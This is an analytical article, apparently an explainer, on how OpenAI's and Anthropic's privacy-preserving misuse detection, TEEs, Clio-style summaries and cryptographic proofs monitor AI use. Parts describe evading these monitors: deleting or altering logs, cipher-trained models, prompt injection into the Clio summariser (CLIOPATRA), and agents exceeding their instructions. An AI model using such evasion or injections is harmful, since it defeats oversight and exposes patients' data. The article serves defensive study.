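For eligible customers on Amazon Bedrock, the temporary ZDR lasts until 31 December 2026. AWS says it will then retain all their Fable traffic for up to 30 days. A Bedrock customer that wants to hold its own logs therefore has less than a month left to set up EFS. Otherwise, it can accept AWS's storage or go back to a model that doesn't require retention.

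### Can anyone fine-tune a Covered Model?

The retention rules apply to prompts and responses, and neither Anthropic nor AWS mentions training files in them. Their pages on these models don't describe any way to fine-tune one either. Amazon was offering to tune Claude models in May, but that was before the first Covered Models came out. Customers therefore seem unable to fine-tune a Covered Model, although Anthropic doesn't explicitly rule it out.

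The rule can still affect a hospital that puts example replies in its prompts instead of fine-tuning. With Fable 5.2 under the default terms, each request would add another copy of those examples to the retained text. A few hundred requests a day would leave thousands of copies in storage by the end of the month.

If Anthropic allowed customers to fine-tune a Covered Model, it would have to decide how long to keep their training files and whether the tuned version was also a Covered Model. Even if it retained the tuned model's prompts and responses, it wouldn't need to keep the training file for 30 days as well.

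### Did competition weaken a safety rule?

Anthropic had feared that competitors wouldn't follow its rule, and OpenAI announced that it wouldn't. Anthropic offered ZDR again within two weeks, but it had almost certainly started consulting companies on the new system before the announcement, since it could hardly have consulted more than 100 of them in that time. Pressure from its own customers may have been enough to change its course even without OpenAI's announcement. Both companies were also selling to many of the same kinds of customer, so they could have reached similar designs independently.

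Competition probably made it harder for Anthropic to keep requiring retention. While a rival offered ZDR on its best models, a bank that refused retention could use those instead of an older Anthropic model. A law requiring every frontier developer to retain prompts would have removed this disadvantage. But if lawmakers had written one in June, they might well have required providers to hold the logs, and companies would have had less reason to develop a form of retention in which customers hold them.

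The temporary ZDR was the clearest concession on safety. Anthropic argued in the same announcement that checking each interaction separately and then discarding the data was "not sufficient", yet that is roughly what happens to an eligible customer's text until it moves to EFS. Anthropic may have judged that these customers were unlikely to cause harm over a few months, though that wouldn't address its concern about stolen credentials. It hasn't published an estimate of the risk it accepted.

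No one has published how much misuse Anthropic caught using the retained data. Anthropic refers to "substantial evidence of attempted misuse" but gives no figures for customers who lost zero data retention in June. Pogorelec cites a case from Anthropic's September threat report, in which an AI agent delegated attacks on about 50 organisations to other agents and kept stolen credentials between sessions. The case is a good reason to look across requests, but it doesn't show that Anthropic discovered the operation because of the new retention rule.

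The most useful figure would be the number of cases that live checks and account records missed but that were found in former ZDR customers' retained text. Anthropic could publish that number without identifying anyone. If it was close to zero, customers lost a good deal of confidentiality under the June rule for little benefit. Several serious cases would make it much harder to justify giving the same kinds of customer ZDR again before EFS was ready.

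## Can misuse be detected when the customer keeps the logs?

Software can look for misuse across many requests without the provider's staff reading them, as long as it can access the stored text. OpenAI's Private Safety Processing (PSP) and Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), the two systems that came out of the dispute over retention, both work this way. They should be fairly good at catching a dishonest employee or a thief with a stolen key, because the customer wants to catch them too. They are much weaker when the customer is the abuser, because the customer keeps the logs.

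### How Private Safety Processing works

Suppose the Toronto hospital has zero data retention (ZDR) with PSP. When a nurse sends a patient's question, OpenAI runs its live checks on it as before. The question and the reply stay on infrastructure the hospital controls. OpenAI's automated systems then examine related exchanges together for patterns, such as someone repeatedly probing the model's safeguards.

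If the software finds a pattern, the hospital gets the full alert. OpenAI says it gets a safety signal containing only the category and severity of the suspected misuse. Its staff can't see the text, even after an alert.

OpenAI can decide from that signal alone whether to enforce its rules against the hospital. Its announcement doesn't specify how severe a signal must be or what the penalties are. The hospital can investigate using its own records, and may choose to send OpenAI some of the text to appeal or explain what happened.

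In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), Sanchit Vir Gogia, chief analyst at Greyhound Research, contrasts OpenAI's approach with Anthropic's original retention rule. He says Anthropic wanted enough content to investigate a case, whereas OpenAI wants to keep the alert and leave the case with the customer. He also points out that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information. Under PSP, that information is kept in the customer's storage.

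OpenAI doesn't specify in its announcement where the software runs. The patient's message can stay in the hospital's storage if the software runs inside the hospital's cloud account, but it has to leave for each check if the software runs on OpenAI's machines. OpenAI refers customers to a setup guide for the technical requirements, and the hospital should settle where the software will run before it signs.

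### When OpenAI stores the logs

In August OpenAI said it was also developing a version in which it would store the text, encrypted with keys that the customer controlled. OpenAI's staff would have no copy of the keys.

Private Retention, formerly called "Eyes Off", is now part of PSP. OpenAI manages the storage, and its staff read the encrypted logs only if the law requires it, but its November documentation doesn't specify who holds the keys. If OpenAI holds them, encryption doesn't prevent its staff from reading the logs, and the hospital is relying on OpenAI's internal controls. The exception for legal demands suggests OpenAI can produce readable text. OpenAI refers customers to an appendix of its technical white paper for more detail, and the hospital should check there who holds the keys.

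Private Retention may not keep everything. For two of its interfaces, Responses and Decisions, OpenAI says it may retain flagged content and "a sample of requests" for automated review. This is kinder to the hospital's privacy than storing every message, but it makes scattered misuse harder to find. Suppose OpenAI kept a random 10% of unflagged requests, and only two harmless-looking requests together revealed an attack. The chance of keeping both would be

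0.10 × 0.10 = 1%

A longer campaign would leave more traces. If it took 200 requests, OpenAI would keep about 20 of them even if none was flagged.

Private Retention also covers fewer functions than ordinary ZDR. Speech transcription, for example, is eligible for ZDR but not for Private Retention. If OpenAI moved the hospital from ZDR to Private Retention, the hospital would need to ask what happened to its patients' voice messages.

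### How Enterprise Frontier Safeguards works

Anthropic lets customers choose each of the three parts of EFS separately: storage in the customer's own cloud account, encryption keys that the customer manages, and fully automated review. A hospital that wants all three should check that each is turned on. None of them changes the model's behaviour, price or rate limits.

According to Pogorelec, neither Anthropic nor its cloud partners keep a copy of the text once it reaches the hospital's storage. Automated systems then analyse a "rolling window" of recent traffic. They look for serious misuse, including attempts to develop hacking or biological capabilities, and for signs that someone has stolen the customer's credentials. They can also detect an AI agent that exceeds its instructions, for instance by exploiting a software flaw to get into an internal database.

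When the software finds possible misuse, it creates what Anthropic calls a Safety Case, which contains no prompts or responses. The hospital's security team can collect it from the hospital's storage or through Anthropic's API, or feed it into the system that gathers its other security alerts. Anthropic's staff don't review the conversation, and Anthropic doesn't train its models or classifiers on it.

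Anthropic runs the detection for customers who buy directly from it. Wells Fargo says, "We keep custody of our data while Anthropic operates the detection." On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud vendor runs the safeguards, and the text stays within the vendor's environment.

Anthropic is less clear than OpenAI about what it learns from an alert. It says flags go directly to the customer, whose "people take it from there". Anthropic doesn't specify in its announcement whether it also gets a record of each flag or can suspend a customer who ignores one. Anthropic's live classifiers would still give it some information about the account.

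Anthropic doesn't charge for EFS, but the hospital pays its cloud vendor for storage and for each read or write the software makes. It may also pay when data leave the vendor's network.

| | ZDR with PSP | Private Retention with PSP | EFS with all three options |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the text is stored | Infrastructure the customer controls | Infrastructure OpenAI manages | The customer's cloud account |
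| Who holds the keys | The customer controls the storage | Unclear; OpenAI promised customer-controlled keys in August | The customer |
| What reads the text | OpenAI's automated systems | OpenAI's automated systems | Automated systems run by Anthropic, AWS or Google |
| What the developer receives | Category and severity | Category and severity | Not specified in Anthropic's announcement |
| Who reviews flagged text | The customer's staff | The customer's staff, using their own records; OpenAI's staff only if the law requires it | The customer's staff |

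### What customers can use now

Both systems are available only to customers the providers accept. OpenAI planned to start rolling out PSP in September, and its documentation now includes both versions. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* notes that OpenAI limits PSP to eligible enterprise and API customers, so people with ordinary ChatGPT plans can't use it.

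EFS has been in public beta since late November. *Anthropic Expands Enterprise Safeguards for Detecting AI Misuse* (Kovacs, 2026) describes it as a way for zero-retention customers to spot misuse spread over many requests. Although the beta is public, customers have to ask Anthropic to confirm that they are eligible, and the request form, Anthropic's *Enterprise Frontier Safeguards*, states that filling it in doesn't guarantee access.

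Bedrock customers may want to check what they would get. Pogorelec includes Bedrock in the beta, but in the documentation for its European sovereign cloud, AWS says the programme "plans to enable" customer-managed keys and customer-owned storage. The European service may be behind the others. A customer there could lose its temporary ZDR on 31 December before it can store its own logs.

### What sealed hardware could prove

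Encryption protects text stored on a disk or sent over a network, but a safety program has to decrypt the text to read it. Someone with full control of the server could then normally copy it from memory. A trusted execution environment (TEE) is a sealed area of a processor that prevents this. The LessWrong post *private ai clouds are the future of inference* explains that a TEE keeps data inaccessible even to a provider with administrator access to the servers, and gives Apple's Private Cloud Compute and Meta's Private Processing for WhatsApp as examples of private clouds.

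The hospital also needs to know that the sealed area exists and that the right program is running inside it. Remote attestation provides evidence of both:

1. The processor computes a fingerprint of the program and its settings, m = H(program, settings), where H is a function that gives a completely different result if even one character changes.
2. The processor signs m, along with a random number from the hospital, using a secret key that the chip's manufacturer built in. The random number stops anyone from reusing an old report.
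3. The hospital checks the signature and compares m with the fingerprint of the version it approved.
4. If they match, the hospital's key system releases the decryption key to that program and no other.

Red Hat's *Enhancing AI inference security with confidential computing* argues that when the developer's model is secret, both the developer and the user should confirm that the environment is genuine. The developer should do so before releasing the key to the model's weights.

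Anthropic and OpenAI have both worked on these techniques. Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Paper* covers attestation and two ways to protect the AI chips that run a model: building the sealed environment into the chip, or connecting the chip to a sealed environment on an ordinary processor. Sai Deep Tetali, who leads a team at OpenAI that builds privacy-preserving infrastructure, argues in the conference talk *Improving Safety with Privacy* that confidential computing and attestation can support safety checks with "stronger, auditable guarantees" than policy alone.

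But OpenAI and Anthropic don't mention sealed hardware or attestation in their announcements of PSP and EFS. Until a customer learns otherwise from the technical documents, it should treat several of the main promises as contractual, including that no employee can look at the text while the software reads it, that the provider keeps no copy afterwards, and that the signal contains only what the provider says it does. The hospital can check for itself that the files are in its own storage, and its audit log should show when the provider's software opened them.

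#### What attestation can't prove

Attestation identifies the program that is running, but doesn't show whether the program is accurate or what it sends out. The hospital or an auditor it trusts would have to examine the program to find out. Providers have good reason to keep their detection methods private, because an attacker could use them to practise evading detection. A confidential audit may therefore be more realistic than publishing the code.

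The hospital would also have to approve a new version each time OpenAI improved its detector, because the fingerprint would change. Weekly updates would mean 52 approvals a year, and a hospital that approved them automatically would lose much of the protection. Tetali lists software updates, appeals and incidents among the challenges of these systems.

A short signal limits how much the provider can learn, whatever the software does. Suppose there are 20 categories and five levels of severity, which makes 100 possible signals. One signal then carries at most

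log₂ 100 ≈ 6.6 bits

A single signal holds less data than computers normally use to store one letter, so it couldn't contain a patient's name. A faulty or malicious program could still leak text by sending many signals, since 1,000 of them could encode about 830 letters. Capping the number of signals would reduce this risk, and the hospital could count its own alerts to check whether the total looked reasonable.

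### Can an abuser delete or change the logs?

If the hospital uses different credentials for the API and its storage, a thief who has stolen only an API key can send requests in the hospital's name but shouldn't be able to open the storage. Evidence of those requests would then be out of the thief's reach. This is a clear improvement on ordinary ZDR, but it fails if the intruder has taken over the hospital's whole cloud account, because an administrator can usually delete files and change who may read them.

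An abusive customer could, from the start, delete the logs, edit them or withdraw the key that lets the software read them. OpenAI and Anthropic don't explain in their announcements how they would respond. The customer would have to act quickly, though, because deleting a conversation doesn't recall an alert that the software has already sent. Detection therefore depends a good deal on how often the software reads the logs, and neither announcement gives a schedule.

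A provider could detect missing or altered logs without keeping any text. The simplest way would be to compare the number of stored exchanges with the number of requests on the customer's bill. If the bill covers 10,000 requests and the storage holds 9,800 exchanges, 200 are missing.

To detect edits as well, the provider could use a chain of fingerprints. For each exchange rᵢ, the software would calculate

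hᵢ = H(hᵢ₋₁, rᵢ, sᵢ)

where hᵢ₋₁ is the previous fingerprint and sᵢ is a random number stored beside the exchange. The provider keeps only the latest fingerprint, which is typically 32 bytes long. If the customer later changes one word of an old conversation, every fingerprint from that point on changes, and the final one no longer matches the provider's copy. The random numbers stop the provider from working out short messages by guessing them and comparing fingerprints.

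This would prove that someone had tampered with the logs, but it couldn't restore them. Write-once storage, which the large cloud vendors offer, could do more by preventing even the customer's administrators from deleting a file for a set period. The providers' announcements don't mention either measure. Either would be a reasonable condition for letting customers hold the logs, since neither requires the provider to see the text.

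#### How long must the customer keep them?

A customer that can set its own deletion schedule could avoid detection without tampering with anything. The Stack, a technology news site, reports that EFS customers can store their data "under their own retention policies". If a company deleted its logs after three days, the software couldn't connect a request on Monday with one on Friday. Anthropic says detection requires keeping data for a "meaningful period", but doesn't give the length of its rolling window in the announcement.

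According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, anyone who sends a company private data deserves to know three things, including how long the company keeps it. Anthropic might prefer to keep the length of its window secret, because an attacker who knew it could wait between steps. But customers have to know how long to store the text, so an attacker with an approved account would probably find out anyway.

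A provider can treat missing logs as a breach of contract and cut off the account. This threat is serious for a bank that uses the model every day, but much less so for someone who has already got what they wanted.

### Can the software connect different customers?

OpenAI lists bad actors who "coordinate across accounts" among the risks PSP should address, and Anthropic says it needs to correlate data across accounts. One customer can have thousands of accounts, so software that reads the hospital's storage could fit both descriptions without reading any other customer's data. The companies don't say in their announcements whether the software also compares logs from different customers.

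That gap matters in cases like that of the hacktivist in Anthropic's 2026 report, who rotated between keys stolen from several owners. Each victim would have logs of only a small part of the campaign, perhaps too little to trigger an alert.

One solution is to load several customers' text into the same program. Many companies would object, since a bank that has promised to keep its clients' records separate won't want them mixed with a hospital's. The software could instead convert each request to a list of numbers that represents its meaning and compare the lists. But the lists can reveal a lot about the original text, so the provider would have to protect them almost as carefully as the text itself.

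The least intrusive method uses only the signals and account details. If five companies' accounts produce severe hacking alerts within an hour, and the requests all come from the same network address, OpenAI could suspect a single attacker without reading the requests. This wouldn't work if each victim's share of the attack looked harmless and produced no signal.

Customers can make linking easier by telling the provider which of their users sent each request. Anthropic suggests that businesses consider giving users IDs and using a cryptographic hash to scramble any IDs they share with it. If two companies hashed the same email address in the same way, they would produce the same ID, so Anthropic could in principle recognise the user without learning the address. But sharing IDs is optional, and an attacker can easily use a different address for each account.

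EFS also divides the monitoring between companies. An attacker who used Claude through Bedrock, Google Cloud and Anthropic's own platform would appear in logs monitored by three different operators. With Private Retention, OpenAI could compare customers' logs more easily because it manages the storage for many of them, but an intruder or a court could also look for all those logs in one place.

### Who clears a false alarm?

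Under both systems, the customer's staff read the flagged conversation and decide whether it was misuse. Many of Anthropic's customers asked for this, and it often makes sense. A hospital pharmacist could quickly see that a nurse's questions about a lithium overdose were part of ordinary care.

Eight members of the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, a group that includes the security chiefs of large US banks, worked with Anthropic on the rules. The center's president, Scott DePasquale, said in Help Net Security that one of their main questions was "under what conditions a human is ever permitted to look."

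The weakness is that a provider can't easily check the customer's verdict. Suppose 100 alerts consist of 90 false alarms, eight cases in which an employee or intruder misused an honest company's account, and two in which the company itself was responsible. The honest companies confirm their eight cases and correctly dismiss the 90 false alarms. The two dishonest ones also say that nothing was wrong. The provider now has 92 dismissed alerts, and the share that were real is

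2 ÷ 92 ≈ 2%

Customer review has been very useful for finding most of the abuse and clearing the innocent. But it can't distinguish the two dishonest companies from the 90 innocent ones, and those two may be the most dangerous.

OpenAI can ask for evidence, but an honest customer may then have to choose between losing access and handing over the text it wanted to protect. The hospital could remove the patient's name before sending the conversation. A fingerprint of the original would prove that a complete copy was genuine, but it wouldn't match the redacted version, so OpenAI would have to trust that the hospital had changed nothing else. The hospital might instead show the full conversation to an outside auditor bound by confidentiality, who would tell OpenAI only whether the alert was justified.

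Small customers may struggle with any of this. Anthropic advises businesses to store an ID for each API call so that they can find offending content themselves. A two-doctor clinic could do that, but it probably has nobody who knows how to respond to an alert about stolen credentials. Gogia thinks zero retention has moved the work of investigating incidents to the customer, and warns that PSP isn't a forensic record for the customer, so the clinic would still need ordinary logs of who used the tool.

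### Can outsiders measure how well it works?

OpenAI and Anthropic gave no detection or false alarm rates when they announced these systems. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* said in August that the technical details weren't public. Gogia thought the design was entirely feasible and that verifying it would be the hard part.

Customers could measure false alarms fairly easily by counting how many alerts their staff dismissed. One hospital might have too few alerts to learn much, but a group of banks could combine their counts without sharing any conversations. The result would depend on reviewers being honest and careful, and it would not measure the misuse that the software missed.

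Someone has to stage misuse and check for alerts to find out what the software misses. Suppose a bank's security team ran 50 harmless simulated attacks, each spread over several days, and the software caught 45. The detection rate would be 90%, with a 95% confidence interval from about 78% to 97%, which is precise enough to tell a useful system from a poor one. The bank would need the provider's permission first, since the simulations might otherwise get its account suspended. Staged attacks might also be easier to catch than real ones.

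The provider could also let outside experts run the tests. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's models, safeguards and monitoring systems from inside the company. Those groups could stage attacks from test accounts that used PSP and compare the results with those from ordinary accounts, without having to read any real customer's data. Published results would be more convincing than customers' endorsements, because a bank can honestly praise where its logs are stored without knowing how many attacks the software would catch.

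Anthropic has promised not to train its classifiers on EFS data, so even if a hospital's reviewers dismiss the same false alarm every week, Anthropic can't use the flagged text to correct the classifiers. Customers could fix this by volunteering examples, perhaps rewritten to remove personal details.

### Do these systems cover fine-tuning?

Neither system was built for fine-tuning. Both versions of PSP exclude training jobs and uploaded files, as ordinary ZDR does, so the hospital's training file stays in OpenAI's ordinary storage. OpenAI lets customers encrypt some stored data with their own keys, but that feature doesn't support fine-tuning on images, so trying to tune a model on clinical photographs in a project with the feature turned on would return an error.

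OpenAI's documentation has no separate rule for requests to a tuned model, so PSP should be able to cover the nurses' messages to it, as ordinary ZDR does. But OpenAI doesn't confirm that it applies the same monitoring across requests to older models. Few customers will have time to find out, because all the models OpenAI lets them tune shut down on 14 January.

Anthropic's retention rules apply to Covered Models, which customers apparently can't tune. Anthropic says all its other models keep their existing terms, so a company that tuned an older Claude model through Amazon wouldn't have to use EFS, and could have ordinary ZDR if AWS allowed it for that model. The tuned model might refuse fewer harmful requests than the original, but nobody at AWS or Anthropic would be looking for patterns in the stored text.

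The providers can defend these priorities, because a tuned GPT-4.1 is much less capable of a serious cyberattack than Fable 5.2. But a less capable model can still do harm. The billing clerk who wanted fake hospital messages, for example, needed only a model that wrote like a nurse and didn't refuse.

Extending PSP or EFS to tuned models would take more than adding those models to a list. If a model had learned to answer in a secret cipher, like some that Egler and colleagues tested, its logs might be unintelligible to software that read nothing else. To monitor such a model properly, the software might also need to examine the training file, which neither system allows for.

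## Can training data be checked without the provider reading it?

Software can check a training file without any employee reading it, and OpenAI and Microsoft already check files this way. Trusting the software is the harder problem, because the customer can't see whether it kept a copy, and a provider that never sees the data can't easily tell what it missed.

Suppose a bank wants a model that recognises fraud during a phone call. It has 5,000 excerpts from recorded calls, each about 512 tokens long, in which callers pose as bank staff and talk customers into moving their savings. The model has to name the type of fraud in 4,800 of them. In the other 200, it has to write the caller's next line, because the bank also wants to rehearse such calls with new employees. A simple filter would classify nearly the whole file as instructions for a crime.

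### Scans that keep only a verdict

In the simplest arrangement, the provider's software runs a classifier over each example, records whether the file passed and deletes its working copy. Microsoft also keeps little from its test of a tuned model. The provider learns almost nothing about the bank's customers, but the bank has to trust that the software did nothing else with the text.

These scans take little enough computation to run on every job, but they miss some harmful content and flag some harmless content. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) compared Anthropic's safety classifiers with a Claude model's assessment of the same chats. The two broadly agreed across groups of similar chats (correlation 0.71). But the classifiers flagged only 60% of the chats in a group asking for an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content, and 31% in a group of unconstrained role-play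 on sensitive themes. They also wrongly flagged requests for help with a CV, programming questions related to security, and the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters.

Those figures are two years old, come from chats rather than training files, and were scored against another model's output, which may be wrong. The errors are still relevant because Tamkin and colleagues suspect that personal details in the CVs triggered the classifiers, and a bank's recorded calls are also full of personal details.

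A verdict without details is as hard to investigate here as in Microsoft's model test. A better design would send the bank the index numbers of the flagged examples, so that it could correct or explain them, and send the provider only the total number flagged.

### Screening and training inside sealed hardware

With a trusted execution environment (TEE), the bank no longer has to take the provider's word for what the software does. A job could work like this:

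1. The bank encrypts its file and keeps the key.
2. The provider starts a program in the TEE that contains both the screen and the training software.
3. The bank checks the hardware's attestation, and its key system releases the key to that program alone.
4. The program screens the file and, if it passes, trains the model on the same copy.
5. The program sends out the verdict, the version of the screen and a fingerprint of the file. It encrypts the tuned weights before they leave.

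Both steps need to use the same copy, because the bank could otherwise submit a clean file for screening and a different one for training.

The protection has to cover the graphics processors (GPUs) that do the training. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) measured how much this slows training on one server with eight GPUs. For a model with 41 billion parameters, each training step took 15.8 seconds with the protection on and 13.95 seconds with it off, a slowdown of 13%. For a model of similar size that uses only some of its weights for each token, the slowdown was 11%. The extra time came entirely from encrypting the traffic between GPUs. With FP8, a more compact number format, the slowdown rose to 24%.

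This seems affordable. The fine-tuning jobs that Egler and colleagues audited cost $120 on average, so taking 13% longer would add about $16 if the price rose in proportion to the time.

Other measurements are less encouraging, though they concern running models rather than training them. *EnclaveX* (2026) reports an overhead of 35% to 63% in tokens processed per second. Asad and Grunseid measured 35% to 39% on a single GPU with standard software, but reduced it to below 1% by changing the software and its settings. Much of the difference may therefore come from engineering. They work for a vendor, Confidential.ai, so an independent test would be useful. They also didn't measure jobs spread over several servers, where the protection blocks a fast route for moving data between machines.

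Asad and Grunseid measured speed and assumed the system was secure. A flaw in the chip could expose the calls, and attestation can't show that the agreed screen works well. The provider also has to seal the machines that serve the tuned model, not just those that train it. On ordinary machines, it would have readable weights and could prompt the model for pieces of the transcripts.

Google has been working for some time on both training and running models in secure enclaves, another name for TEEs. *Confidential Neural Computing* (Woodworth and Yao, 2024) describes a framework for doing this with generative models, intended to let products learn from sensitive user data.

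#### Training on data that stays encrypted

Homomorphic encryption goes further by letting a computer calculate with encrypted data without ever decrypting it. The bank wouldn't have to trust a chip manufacturer, but the calculations are very slow. According to Zama's *Concrete ML v1.8*, fine-tuning a Llama model with 8 billion parameters on 100,000 tokens takes around 70 hours and costs about $500 on a network of 100 consumer GPUs. The bank's file contains 2.56 million tokens. If the time and cost grew in proportion, one pass through it would take

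25.6 × 70 hours ≈ 1,800 hours

or about 75 days, and cost $12,800. Zama, which makes the software, expected later versions to be about four times faster and cheaper.

Another obstacle, besides speed, is that if the provider ran its screen on the encrypted file, the verdict would be encrypted too, and only the bank could read it. The provider would then need proof that the bank was reporting the verdict honestly.

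### Summaries in place of the records

A provider may want to know what a file is about, which a pass-or-fail result doesn't show. Anthropic built Clio in 2024 to answer this question for chats. A Claude model reads each chat and writes a short description of the task, leaving out private details. Other software converts the descriptions to lists of numbers and uses them to group similar descriptions. A second model gives each group a title and a summary, and another check removes summaries that contain private information. Clio also drops groups that come from too few chats or accounts.

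Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 invented chats whose topics they already knew. It put 94% of them in the right broad category, compared with 5% for random guessing. A run on 100,000 chats cost $48.81, so summarising the bank's file at that rate would cost about $2.44.

Clio has also found abuse that was not visible in individual chats. It found a large group of requests from many accounts for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No single chat broke Anthropic's rules, but investigators found that the accounts were coordinated and banned them. To find abuse this way, Anthropic switched off the minimum group sizes and the final privacy check, and let authorised staff trace results to accounts. This makes Clio much less private than the version Anthropic uses for research.

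#### What a summary of a training file would leave out

Clio wasn't designed for training files. All 5,000 of the bank's examples come from one account, so requiring a minimum number of accounts per group would remove every group. The provider would have to count something else, such as the bank customers on the calls. Checking one customer's file would also be a new use of the tool, since the general version never analyses a specific customer's behaviour, according to Anthropic's *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data*.

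Dropping small groups is a bigger problem because it can hide an attack. In one of the attack files Egler and colleagues built, only 1% of the examples were adversarial. The same share of the bank's file would be 50 examples, and if they covered several topics, each group could fall below the minimum. Tamkin and colleagues acknowledge that Clio can't identify rare behaviour or prove that something is absent. They also don't ban accounts automatically based on its results.

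A summary can also make harmless data look bad. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), guidance for outside researchers using Clio (now called Anthropic Insights), warns that the tool's descriptions sometimes "assume the worst". The model's instructions favour descriptions that clearly identify harm, and the model tends to find a problem when asked for one. It may describe ordinary legal guidance as "uncredentialed legal advice", and it could easily describe the bank's fraud examples as "scripts for stealing customers' savings".

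Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) reports that outside researchers first tested their questions on a public collection of chats, but some questions that worked well there gave misleading categories on real Claude traffic. It adds that such errors are hard to catch because nobody can read the underlying conversations.

#### How summaries can leak or lie

Anthropic asked privacy specialists at Imperial College London to try to identify people from the 2026 summaries. They had two weeks and couldn't identify anyone, though they linked one group of sessions to a popular open-source project.

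*CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) assumes a stronger attacker, who can add their own chats. The attacker knows a patient's age, gender and one symptom, and writes chats that resemble the patient's so that Clio will group them together. Hidden instructions in those chats tell the summarising model to reveal the patient's illness. The researchers tested this on their own copy of Clio with 100 invented patients.

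With one set of open models, the attack extracted the illness from 65% of the target chats and was almost never wrong when it gave an answer. With Claude models, its best version identified the illness for 39% of patients, compared with 22% for a model guessing from the known details. The attack worked less well in larger collections. Among 100,000 chats, an attacker who knew five symptoms could extract the illness with certainty from only 2% of the targets when Clio ran on Claude.

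Anthropic considers the attack impractical because an outsider wouldn't know when to plant the chats and most of them would never be sampled. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the protection then depends on how hard it is to insert enough chats, and that wider access for researchers gives more people a reason to try. Anthropic's argument is reasonable for a random sample of a huge service, but it wouldn't apply to a training file, because the customer writes the whole file.

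A malicious customer could use the same attack to deceive the provider. In a stealthier version, the planted chats made the summarising model produce a harmless-looking sentence that the attacker had chosen. Someone uploading phishing scripts could similarly try to get them summarised as customer service conversations.

#### Summaries with a mathematical guarantee

Differential privacy limits how much any single record can affect what comes out. A method M satisfies it if, for any two files x and x′ that differ by one record, and any set of possible outputs E,

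Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

A smaller ε (epsilon) means more privacy, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. With ε = 1 and δ = 0, adding one customer's call can make any particular summary at most 2.7 times as likely.

*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) redesigns Clio's process to meet this definition. It adds random noise when forming the groups and counting their sizes. A model then picks up to five keywords for each chat from a fixed list, the software adds noise to the keyword counts, and another model writes the summary from the most common keywords alone. Because the last model never sees the chats, hidden instructions in them can't reach it directly.

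Google already uses a related system for its Recorder app. *Toward provably private insights into AI use* (Lagzdin and Ramage, 2025) describes how a model inside a TEE sorts transcripts by topic. Only totals with added noise leave the TEE, with ε = 1 for each user. The code is open, so outsiders can inspect it and check that the hardware is running it. *Toward provably private analytics and insights into GenAI use* (Cheu, Lagzdin and colleagues, 2025) gives the technical details. Google says the guarantee is subject to "known weaknesses in current-generation TEEs".

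This combination could work well for training files. The provider could ask how many of the bank's examples teach the model to write a scam. If each customer appeared in only one example, the usual noise at ε = 1 would change the total by more than ten only about once in 20,000 times. The provider could learn that there were roughly 200 such examples without learning anything definite about any one customer. The same noise would hide a single dangerous example, so a provider looking for one would need another method.

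### Federated learning and the hidden poisoned update

Federated learning is an older way to train a model on data that the organiser doesn't see. Suppose 100 banks train a shared model, each on its own calls, and send back only an update, which is a list of changes to the weights. An update can still reveal something about the calls, so the banks may hide it with secure aggregation. In a common version, each pair of banks agrees on a random list of numbers. One bank adds the list to its update and the other subtracts it. Bank i sends

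yᵢ = Δᵢ + (lists it adds) − (lists it subtracts)

where Δᵢ is its real update. Each yᵢ looks random, but the lists cancel out when the organiser adds everything together:

y₁ + y₂ + … + y₁₀₀ = Δ₁ + Δ₂ + … + Δ₁₀₀

The organiser gets the total without seeing any bank's contribution. Google Research's *Private analytics via zero-trust aggregation* describes a newer design that combines cryptography with TEEs so that Google can obtain only anonymised totals.

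Secure aggregation also hides saboteurs. A poisoned update 100 times the normal size can dominate the average, and the organiser can't see which bank sent it.

One defence requires each bank to supply a zero-knowledge proof, a cryptographic proof that its update is no larger than a limit B, without revealing the update. One saboteur among 100 banks could then shift the average by at most B ÷ 100, and ten working together by at most B ÷ 10. The limit stops attacks that rely on very large updates, but a saboteur could still send small, carefully chosen updates over many rounds.

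Akgül, Borg and colleagues (2025), in *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*, suggest randomly triggered audits as a complement to such proofs. If the organiser examined 5% of updates and could recognise a poisoned one, a bank that cheated in 20 rounds would be caught at least once with probability

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 64%

The audited updates would no longer be hidden, unless the audit itself ran inside a TEE.

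### Proofs about a file that nobody sees

A size limit is easy to prove because the calculation is short. The bank would have to prove much more about a training file. It would start by publishing a commitment, a short string computed from the file that reveals nothing about the contents but prevents the bank from changing them later. It could then try to prove two statements about the hidden file D:

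screen(D) = pass

train(original weights, D) = tuned weights

The provider needs to know both that the file is clean and that the bank trained the model on that file. It wouldn't have to trust the bank or a chip manufacturer, but it would still depend on how well the screen works.

The first proof is expensive but conceivable. Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, estimate that proving one pass of 512 tokens through a model with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters takes 41 to 59 seconds on one GPU. Their method hides the model rather than the text, but the calculation is similar. At 50 seconds each, the bank's 5,000 excerpts would take

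5,000 × 50 seconds ≈ 69 hours

The bank could divide the work among many GPUs, but the screen would still be a small model, and small models tend to be worse at recognising subtle attacks.

The second proof is much harder because it has to cover every training step. Liang and colleagues cite an earlier system, Kaizen, which takes 882 seconds to prove each step for an image model with 10.1 million parameters. At four excerpts per step, one pass through the bank's file would take 1,250 steps, so the proof would take almost 13 days even for that tiny model.

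Akgül and colleagues report 16.8 to 31.2 seconds per step for LoRA fine-tuning of language models, which would cut the time needed for the proof to between six and eleven hours. The proof would also show that the training data stayed within declared limits on how much came from each source. But their abstract doesn't give the size of the model behind these timings, and several paragraphs of the paper are about Wi-Fi sensing and keystroke eavesdropping, which have little to do with the method. A year later, Liang and colleagues still called a proof of every step impractical for large language models. The faster figures need independent confirmation before anyone relies on them.

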